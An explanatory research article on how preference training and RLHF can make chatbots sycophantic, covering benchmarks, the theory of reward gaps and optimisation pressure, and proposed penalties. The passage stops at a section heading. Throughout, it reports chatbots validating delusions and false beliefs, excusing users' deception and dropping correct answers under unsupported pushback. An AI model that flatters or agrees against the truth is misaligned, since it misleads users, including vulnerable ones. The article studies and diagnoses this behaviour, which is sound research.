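# Why AI training can favour validating users over being accurate, and why the cause is hard to diagnose

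## What it means for a chatbot to validate a belief, and how chatbots are trained

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. Companies train these models to answer helpfully, but a known fault in them is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first documented it systematically in 2022. It became widely known in 2025, when newspapers and magazines began to report on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with a chatbot.

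*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model for its answer. One reply calls the user brilliant and gives 5, while another gives 6. The first reply is a validation, meaning a response that confirms a user's belief, decision or self-image, whether or not it deserves confirming. The second is a correction. A chatbot can also validate or correct a user who writes that the neighbours are sending coded messages with their porch light, where the wrong response could do more harm than a subtraction error.

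### The forms of sycophancy

Agreement with a false claim has the clearest definition. Vennemeyer and colleagues write *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's answer and *y\** for the correct answer. An answer that matches the user's claim (*y* = *c*) is sycophantic agreement if the claim is wrong (*c* ≠ *y\**) and genuine agreement if it is right (*c* = *y\**).

A model can also give in to the user after it has already answered correctly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests this with exam-style multiple-choice questions. After the model answers, the user objects in one of eleven wordings of varying force, such as the blunt "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model fails if it switches to a wrong option. In other versions of the test, the user only asks "Are you sure?" In both cases,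 the user expresses displeasure or doubt but gives no evidence. Researchers use "sycophantic agreement" both for endorsing a false claim and for dropping a correct answer in this way.

A chatbot can give unearned praise without getting any fact wrong, for example by calling a mediocre poem luminous. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which draws on research into human flatterers, points out that flattery can be accurate in its information and still biased in its evaluation.

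Chatbots can also endorse a user's conduct. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had been pretending to a girlfriend of two years to be broke. OpenAI's GPT-4o cleared the poster, saying the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. A single verdict like this could reflect an odd moral code rather than sycophancy, so Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had a model rewrite each one from the other party's side. Across eleven models, the newest of which was GPT-5, the chatbots told both parties that they were not at fault in 48% of cases, a result that no consistent moral code would produce.

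The same study found that models validated the user in 72% of replies to ordinary requests for advice, compared with 22% for human respondents. This difference is harder to interpret, because it measures how far the models depart from what people usually write, and reassuring someone who is nervous about making friends is hardly a fault.

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts split over whether it includes softened feedback or a comforting tone. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with a checkable error, and only one studied the less obvious habit of lowering standards to spare the user. A model's ranking can depend on which form a benchmark measures.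 Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which is built on factual rebuttals, but as the least on ELEPHANT. The reason a model agrees with false sums may therefore have little to do with why it praises bad poems.

### What sycophancy is not

A model that has never learned the capital of Australia may agree with a user who says it is Sydney. The reply looks like sycophancy, but its cause is ignorance. To separate the two, experimenters first ask each question without stating an opinion and keep only the questions that the model gets right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to answer correctly after the answer options have swapped places. A question then counts towards the sycophancy rate if even one wrong opinion from the user flips the answer, which is a demanding standard. Sycophancy in this sense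 is the difference that the user's belief makes to the answer, whereas hallucination is false information that a model produces without such prompting.

A chatbot is often right to change its answer. If a user quotes a reliable textbook, for example, the chatbot should take that into account. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. On their account, a chatbot is at fault when it gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

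Politeness and warmth can accompany sycophancy, but they are not sycophancy in themselves. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only when three conditions hold. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a flattering picture of themselves. The response must shift towards that cue. The shift must also damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving out a correction or overstating the evidence. Suppose a chatbot tells the user with the porch light that being watched is a frightening thought, and that nothing described so far suggests a code. It has acknowledged the user's feelings without endorsing anything false. If it left out the second point, the reply would start to look like agreement. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is still fairly uncertain how well it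 works in practice.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, build a similar distinction into an automated grader. It first labels the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader marks the model down only when it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. It matched the majority label of three human raters on 275 of 299 examples. Studies that instead score all agreement as sycophancy will report high rates wherever users are mostly right.

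People don't always like a reply better when it validates them more. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), moderate validation made a chatbot seem warmer, more trustworthy and more competent, but too much could make it seem biased or not critical enough.

### How developers train a chatbot

Chatbots are trained in several stages, each of which gives the model a different kind of signal. Most companies keep their training methods private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.

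**Pretraining** comes first. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The objective rewards likely text, so it favours true statements only to the extent that the training text is true. A dialogue in which one speaker humours another is as useful for learning to predict text as one in which the speaker objects. Users' approval has no direct role yet.

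In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer trains the model to imitate good responses to example prompts. The smaller "thinking" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Most were mathematics and code, and other models wrote many of the responses. A model trained this way learns the style of the responses as well as their content. If the examples lean towards agreeing with the user, the model probably will too, even before anyone has scored responses for how much a user would like them.

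The next kind of training data is **preference data**, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. This is where what users like and what is true can differ most plainly, because the label doesn't record why a response was chosen. A rater who shares the user's false belief, doesn't check it, or just prefers the friendlier reply will mark a validating response as better, and the data will look the same as if that response had been chosen for its accuracy. The labels don't have to come from people. For its thinking models, the Olmo team built 200,000 pairs by taking one response from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, then always labelling the strong model's response as better, without checking which response was true.

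A **reward model** is trained on these labels to score responses. Given a prompt *x* and a response *y*, it returns a number *r(x, y)*. In the standard form, the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* is σ(*r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)*), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The reward model then scores responses that no rater has seen. If the preferred responses in the labelled pairs tended to agree with the user more than the rejected ones did, the model may give higher scores to agreement in general, including on topics where the original raters would have recognised that the user was wrong.

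**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses that score to change the chatbot. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model as it stands before this step is the base policy, a probability distribution over possible responses. To keep the new policy π from drifting too far from the base policy π₀, developers usually maximise

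average *r(x, y)* − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another and β sets the price of moving. A low β means strong optimisation pressure, and any error in the reward model then has more room to shape behaviour.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which Olmo 3 uses, achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The implicit reward is β · ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), which is higher the more training has raised a response's probability above its starting value. The model learns any gap between approval and truth directly from the labels.

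In the last stage, **reinforcement learning on checkable answers**, a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code to see if it works. Flattering the user doesn't improve the score. But most of the beliefs people bring to a chatbot about their marriages, talents or neighbours can't be checked this way. Olmo 3's final stage also includes general chat, which another language model judges, so a preference for pleasant answers can return. A company may also use engagement signals (measures of whether users like or return to the product) in later rounds of training, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

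### Looking inside a model

Some of the evidence on causes comes from inside the model, and describing it requires a few terms. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position in the text to another, for example from the user's stated opinion to the place where the answer begins. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as "this claim is false", by taking a weighted sum of the activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues get their weights by taking the average activations for responses that show a behaviour and subtracting the average for responses that don't. Ablation means switching off a component, or removing a signal, to see how behaviour changes. It is a stronger test of cause than a probe because, as Shapira and colleagues note, a signal can predict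 a behaviour without helping to produce it.

### Two conjectures and three questions

The idea that training favours validation over truth spread through press reports on delusions. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published an article by Miles Klee about people who had lost partners and relatives to spiritual fantasies fed by chatbots. Nate Sharadin, a fellow at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, speculated in the article that AI training puts support for a user's subjective experience ahead of objective truth. He said people prone to psychological trouble now had an "always-on, human-level conversational partner" to share their delusions with. A month later Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested chatbots may be primed to entertain delusions because companies build them for engagement, which favours conversations that keep users hooked.

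Sharadin and Yudkowsky are both conjecturing, and they propose different causes. If Sharadin is right, sycophancy should appear wherever the training signal prefers agreement, including in a research model that nobody sells. Yudkowsky suggests that commercial aims are the main cause, in which case sycophancy should grow when a company trains on ratings or return visits. Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that engagement cannot be the only cause. Its preference labels come from the relative strength of models and from an AI judge, not from customers, yet Blank and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter version dropped correct answers under pushback 32% of the time after DPO. This evidence is not conclusive, because Olmo 3 learned partly from the outputs of other companies' models and could have picked up sycophancy from them.

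Someone who asks why a chatbot validated a delusion may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

Why models tend to validate users at all is a question about training in general. Sharadin and Yudkowsky were both addressing that question, but their remarks appeared in articles about particular people, so a reader could easily take them as explanations of what happened to those people.

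Researchers can study why one version of a model validates users more than another by comparing two versions that differ in a known way. The Olmo 3 model dropped its correct answer in 12% of challenges before the DPO stage and in 32% afterwards. Something in that stage raised the rate, but the comparison doesn't explain why language models are prone to agree in the first place.

The Olmo figures can't show why a model validated a particular belief in a particular response. The later model gives way on 32 of every 100 challenges, but the earlier model already gave way on 12, so the extra training may or may not have made the difference in any single failure. The wording of the response is not much help either. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text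 of the responses identified the mode with 57.8% accuracy, whereas the model's activations separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Two validating replies can read almost alike but come from different processes inside the model, which are hard to tell apart from the transcript alone.

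## Theory: when optimising for approval increases agreement with false beliefs

Developers who train a chatbot on ratings use approval as a stand-in for quality. Goodhart's law describes how such stand-ins can fail. It comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of a 1975 paper), which reviewed an approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and then had trouble running. The law, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. For chatbots, the regularity is that people tend to approve of good answers. It may hold among the answers a model gives before training but fail among the answers that training on approval selects.

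In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several features of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine eventually increases those features by reducing the others. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, this leaves the person worse off than at the start. If a company trains a chatbot on approval alone, accuracy is one of the features left out.

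This argument is too general to predict sycophancy, though. It assumes a trade-off between accuracy and approval, but a chatbot can often write a correction that people also like. Predicting whether training on approval makes a model agree with more false beliefs requires a more specific theory, one that accounts for which of the model's responses people approve of.

### How optimisation pressure changes the agreement rate

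*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers prompts that convey a false belief, either openly or through the way the user frames a question. (This is a different team from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who wrote about in-context updating.) For each response *y* to such a prompt *x*, let *A* be 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A model's sycophancy is the average of *A* over its responses to these prompts.

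Training maximises the RLHF objective from the previous section, average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Since a low β means strong pressure, it is easier to work with *t* = 1/β and call *t* the pressure. If the optimisation is exact, the best policy has a simple form:

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*t* · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

In this idealised picture, training multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by *Z*, the average weight under the base policy, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore only changes the relative probabilities of responses the base policy could already produce.

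Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing response scores 1.0 and every correcting response scores 0.5. At pressure 1, the agreeing responses have a total weight of 0.3 × e^1.0 ≈ 0.82 and the correcting ones 0.7 × e^0.5 ≈ 1.15. The agreement rate is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 1.15), or 41%. At pressure 4, the agreement rate rises to 76%.

The penalty keeps the model from agreeing all the time, even though agreement always scores higher. At pressure 4, β is 0.25, and a policy of constant agreement would get an average reward of 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.70. Staying at 30% agreement would get 0.65 with no penalty. Agreeing 76% of the time gets 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.11, and the resulting 0.77 is the highest possible total.

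The paper's first theorem gives the change in agreement for any set of rewards. The agreement rate after training is the base policy's average of *A* · e^(*t* · *r*), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the starting rate leaves

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(*t* · *r*)) / *Z*,

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement rises exactly when the agreeing responses tend to carry more weight. In the example at pressure 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1.65) ≈ 0.225 and *Z* is 1.97, which gives the rise of 11 percentage points. Nothing in the proof is special to sycophancy. With a different *A*, the same equation would describe how training changes the share of responses that contain a bulleted list.

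When each response either agrees or corrects, the equation splits into parts that are easier to interpret. Write *p* for the base policy's agreement rate, *m*₁ for the average weight of its agreeing responses and *m*₀ for that of its correcting ones. Then

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

The sign of *m*₁ − *m*₀ determines whether agreement rises or falls. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) limits the size of the change, and it is close to zero when the base policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If the model in the example had started by agreeing only 1% of the time, pressure 4 would have raised that to 7%, not 76%. A single reward model could therefore leave a chatbot's arithmetic almost unchanged but greatly change its answers about people's marriages, because the base policy's arithmetic answers hardly varied to begin with. Even so, a sevenfold rise from 1% could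 matter for a product with a billion users.

### The reward gap and the tail effect

Under weak pressure, the exponential weight is roughly 1 + *t* · *r*, and the change in agreement is roughly

*t* · *p*(1 − *p*) · (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses).

The last bracket is the reward gap. In the example it is 0.5, so the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 points at pressure 1, close to the exact 11.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the gap, weighted by *p*(1 − *p*), is positive on average over a set of prompts, sycophancy on that set rises when the pressure is weak enough. The theorem doesn't give a threshold for how weak the pressure must be.

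Under stronger pressure, a few responses with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose 10% of the agreeing responses score 3, perhaps because they are unusually eloquent, while the other 90% score 0 and all corrections score 0.5. The average agreeing response now scores 0.3, so the reward gap is −0.2 and we would expect training to reduce agreement. At pressure 0.2, training reduces it slightly, from 30% to 29.6%. Above a pressure of about 0.37, training increases agreement instead, and at pressure 1 the model agrees 43% of the time. The eloquent responses account for all of this increase, rising from 3% of the model's output to 30%, while the ordinary agreeing responses fall from 27% to 13%.

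Stronger optimisation can also reduce agreement with false beliefs. In the paper's example, agreeing responses all get a moderate score while a few corrections get a very high one, so agreement rises under weak optimisation and falls under strong optimisation. A developer therefore can't safely predict the effect of a long training run from a short one, even if the reward model stays the same.

How bad this can get depends on how extreme the scores are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards whose errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. With such rewards, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and being no more useful than it. The KL penalty doesn't rule these policies out. The paper also examines the scores of two open reward models and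 finds them mostly consistent with light tails, where this can't happen. That is only partly reassuring about sycophancy, because the reversal in the example doesn't need a heavy tail, only one agreeing response in ten with a score of 3.

Developers can also apply pressure without any further training, through best-of-*N* selection. The model writes *N* responses and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, Shapira and colleagues derive

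change in agreement = *N* · Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1)),

where *U* is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking of the responses matters here. In the first example, every agreeing response outranks every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all *N* responses are corrections. The agreement rate is 1 − 0.7^*N*, which is 51% for two responses and 76% for four. It would be the same if the reward gap were 0.01 instead of 0.5. Real scores overlap, which makes the effect gentler.

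The tail effect appears here too. With the eloquent responses from the second example, choosing the best of three responses cuts agreement from 30% to 11%, because corrections outrank most agreeing responses. Choosing the best of 32 raises it to 62%, because a sample that large is likely to include one of the eloquent ones. A developer who tried only three samples would probably conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

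### How preference data creates a reward gap

So far we have taken the rewards as given. In a real system, the reward model learns them from preference data, usually by fitting the logistic formula from the previous section, known as the Bradley-Terry model. By this formula, if raters prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability *P*, the reward for *a* minus the reward for *b* is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), which is called the log-odds.

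A small bias is enough to produce the first example. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing response 62% of the time, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. Pressure 4 raises these odds to the fourth power, giving about 7.4 to 1, so the model changes as much as it would at pressure 1 if raters had preferred agreement 88% of the time.

A rater's choice between two agreeing responses has no bearing on the reward gap, because it shows which kind of agreement people like but not whether they prefer agreement to correction. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, can show that. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, across mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. They prove that this bias equals the reward gap if raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited.

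This bias favours whatever the user thinks, whichever side of a debate they are on. Raters might prefer agreement both when one user claims that a tax cut paid for itself and when another claims that no tax cut ever could. Balancing a dataset between political camps would therefore not remove the bias.

Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs even when the gap is negative. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obsequious that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, so the gap, which is their weighted average, is −0.09. The few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. If the figures are reversed, so that 90% of agreeing responses win 40% of the time and 10% win 99% of the time, raters choose agreement in only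 46% of pairs and the gap is +0.09.

The first case is not very reassuring, because a negative gap determines only under weak pressure (here, below about 0.1) whether agreement rises or falls. Beyond that, the ordinary agreeing responses gain more than the grovelling ones lose, so a model that started at 30% agreement would reach 37% at pressure 1.

Raters' preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every response a single score and so can't represent a circle in which people prefer *b* to *d*, *d* to *c* and *c* to *b*. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with such a circle among four responses, where the mixed-pair bias is +0.32 but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07. They also show how large the misfit must be before a positive bias can produce a negative gap. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities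 are wrong by ε on average, then the gap is at least the bias minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With a bias of 0.5 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the gap is at least about 0.28 if the average error is two percentage points, but is no longer guaranteed to be positive if the error is five points.

### Mixing accuracy with approval

Developers often combine several signals into one reward, and the reward gap is then the weighted sum of their separate gaps. Suppose an accuracy signal favours correction by 1 and an approval signal favours agreement by 1. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, the combined gap is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, it is +0.1. For a model that starts at 30% agreement, pressure 4 lowers the rate to 8% in the first case and raises it to 39% in the second, although only the weights differ. This is one reason to look at the thumbs-up ratings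 that OpenAI added to its training signals before the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

The same weighted sum can increase agreement with beliefs that nobody can check. If a user asks whether a sibling is secretly jealous, an accuracy signal may score both kinds of response equally and so contribute a gap of 0. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then give a gap of +0.3, and a pressure of 4 raises agreement from 30% to 59%. So a mixture that makes a chatbot better at correcting arithmetic could make it worse at questioning what people believe about their families, and a developer who tested it only on questions with known answers would see only the improvement.

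### Does it matter who does the rating?

Raters may prefer agreement because it is friendlier or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared belief matters much, the bias towards agreement will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which they call author-coupled labelling. They haven't tested this conjecture.

Some invented numbers show why it is plausible. Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception. Those who hold it prefer the agreeing response 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. People who state the misconception in a prompt generally believe it, so if they rate the answers, they prefer the agreeing response in 80% of comparisons, and the log-odds of that preference are +1.39. If a random sample of people rates the answers instead, they prefer the agreeing response in only 40% of comparisons,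 and the log-odds are −0.41. At pressure 1, a model that started at 30% agreement would end at 63% with the first set of ratings and at 22% with the second.

Independent raters would help less with popular errors. If 80% of people held the misconception, raters would still prefer the reply that agrees with it in 70% of comparisons. Independent raters should help most with a belief peculiar to one person, such as the idea that the neighbours are signalling with their porch light, provided the raters aren't drawn to the more comforting reply.

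Existing datasets differ in who rates the answers, but they don't settle whether the conjecture is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preferred responses lean towards validation on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and hardly at all in a dataset called Community Alignment. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated, so most of those raters can't have written the prompt. This contrast fits the conjecture, but the largest lean was in a third dataset, for which paid workers judged the answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The datasets also differ in language, subject matter and how the responses were produced, any of which could account for the difference. A better test would have the person who wrote each prompt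 and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

### The agreement penalty

If the trouble is a reward gap, one remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues consider all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, and ask which of them is closest, in KL terms, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. There is exactly one, and training with a corrected reward produces it:

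corrected reward = *r* − λ · *A*, on prompts that convey a false belief,

with λ equal to ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀) / *t*, or to zero if that number is negative.

In the first example, a penalty of λ = 0.5 gives agreeing responses the same score as corrections, 0.5, so agreement stays at 30% at any pressure. In the example with the eloquent responses, the right penalty rises with the pressure, from 0 at pressure 0.2 to about 0.57 at pressure 1 and about 1.92 at pressure 4.

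The penalty prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but it does not remove the sycophancy already in the base policy. It also controls only how often the model agrees, not how it agrees. With the eloquent responses and a correct penalty at pressure 1, agreement remains at 30%, but the eloquent share of agreeing responses rises from a tenth to more than two-thirds. Users would encounter agreement as often as before, but in a form that might be more persuasive.

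Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single λ for all prompts that convey a false belief. This keeps the average agreement rate from rising, although it can still rise on particular prompts.

Any version of the penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. This can be hard, because a response may endorse a belief through which details it includes, and a neutral reply can look like a soft endorsement. The system must also identify when the user's belief is false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

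Even a fairly good detector can fail under optimisation pressure. Suppose it misses 20% of agreeing responses in the first example, and the developer applies the penalty of 0.5 to the rest. At pressure 4, agreement still rises from 30% to 49%. Training favours the sycophantic responses that the detector misses, so they now make up about 65% of agreeing responses.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried something similar. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to score how sycophantic a response was, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then had an open model, OpenChat-3.5, comment on 300 poems, with prompts saying that the user either liked or disliked the poem. With best-of-*N* selection on the original reward, the user's opinion swayed the feedback more as *N* grew towards 32, but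 with the corrected reward it swayed the feedback less.

This shows that a penalty can reduce unearned praise under mild optimisation pressure. The two researchers warn that probes can be brittle, and full reinforcement learning would be much more likely to find the probe's mistakes than choosing among 32 responses is. There is also no correct verdict on a poem, so the experiment didn't need the other half of the detector, which identifies false beliefs.

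### Unlimited data and exact optimisation

The theorems assume ideal conditions that real systems do not meet. The result about mixed pairs assumes a reward model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, and the exponential formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models trained on limited data. Because human labels are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score from the large one rose at first and later fell. The small models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and more data generally helped.

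This is a different problem from the one Shapira and colleagues describe, though both may occur in the same system. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model fails to learn what the raters want. Mixed-pair bias creates a reward gap when the reward model learns perfectly what the raters want, and they want agreement. Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces the learning error but not the raters' bias. With too few ratings, the learned gap could be larger or smaller than the raters' real bias, so a developer can't reliably predict one from the other.

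Exact optimisation is also unrealistic. In the same experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. A run that stops early may not reach the policy given by the exponential formula. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its base policy than best-of-*N* selection did for a similar gain, so distance from the base policy is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimise. The percentages in the examples above are therefore illustrations. The direction of each effect is more likely to hold in practice, and there is some evidence that it does. When Shapira and colleagues measured the gaps in public reward models, the sign of the gap predicted whether best-of-*N* selection would raise or lower agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model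 with AI judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness. The difference in unwarranted agreement between the two conditions grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

Perhaps the theory's least realistic assumption is that the rewards for one prompt depend only on comparisons made for that prompt. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a tendency to favour agreement can spread from one topic to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this could happen even with a dataset in which most of the users' claims are valid and raters were right to prefer agreement. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy can pass into a model even through preference pairs that look neutral. A developer could therefore remove the bias from every mixed pair and still end up with a model that agrees too much.

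## What people and reward models prefer

By the covariance theorem, training on approval raises agreement with false beliefs only when agreeing responses tend to carry more weight than corrections. This condition could easily fail, because people might value being corrected or reward models might learn to score accurate responses highest. Researchers have looked for a bias towards agreement in the choices of paid raters, the scores of reward models, and the opinions of people who have just told a chatbot about a quarrel.

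### What preference labels reward

The search for a cause began at Anthropic with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper showed that five AI assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, deferred to users on a range of tasks. A user who suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27 percentage points. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the team then examined a sample of such feedback.

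They took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison φ was +1 if response *a* had more of the feature, −1 if response *b* did, and 0 if they were level. The team then fitted the formula

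probability that a rater prefers *a* = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each weight α measures how much a feature matters when the others are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward written out as a sum of named features. On pairs that the team had held back, it predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so the 23 features predict raters' choices about as well as a large reward model does.

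No single feature changed the probability that people would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest features. It ranked first in the version of the paper that Sharma and colleagues published in 2024, above being authoritative, empathetic or relevant. When they varied the details of the analysis, it remained among the most predictive features but did not always come first.

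This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because a response can match the user's beliefs when those beliefs are true, and the regression also found that raters favour truthful responses. A response that endorses a false belief gains from matching the user but loses from being untruthful, so the sign of the reward gap depends on which effect is larger. If nobody can check the belief, there may be no loss to offset the gain. Even a preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, which in the idealised theory would take a model from 30% agreement to 53% under a pressure of 4.

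Later work looked beyond stated beliefs. Cheng and colleagues applied the measures from their ELEPHANT benchmark to preference datasets and found that the datasets reward what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. It includes reassurance, vague advice and a failure to question the user's premises. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents left the user's framing unchallenged 60% of the time, compared with 88% for models. Raters who choose such a reply may be rewarding tact, so this result doesn't establish a bias against truth either. Datasets also vary, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no lean towards validation in Community Alignment.

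### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

A more direct test is to show raters a false belief and make them choose between agreement and correction. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by asking Claude 2 how likely each was to be true, and counted those it rated most likely as the hardest.

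They then compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against two kinds of correction. One, written by a person, only stated that the user was wrong. The other, written by a model, also explained why. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the responses. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

This reward model scored the agreeing response above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% is therefore probably due to the bare correction's lack of explanation. Just saying "that's wrong" is not very helpful, and a developer could avoid that part of the problem by training the chatbot to explain its corrections.

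The 45% is also a poor guide to how often ordinary agreement beats ordinary correction. For each misconception, the team generated 4,096 agreeing responses and kept the one that a closely related reward model scored highest, but they did not select the corrections this way. The result is therefore better read as a fair guide to what strong optimisation might find. Gaps in the reward model's knowledge could also explain part of the result. The hardest misconceptions are the ones that Claude 2 itself tended to believe, and a reward model with similar gaps could not identify the correction as true.

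Sharma and colleagues also showed crowd-workers the agreeing responses and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. The workers couldn't use the internet, and none of them was the user who held the belief. They generally preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This looks more like people being fooled by a good argument than enjoying agreement. The team concludes that ratings from non-experts may not be enough to remove sycophancy. Using better-informed raters, or giving raters time to check, should help if error is the main cause, but would help much less if raters knew the truth and liked agreement anyway.

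### Optimising against one company's reward model

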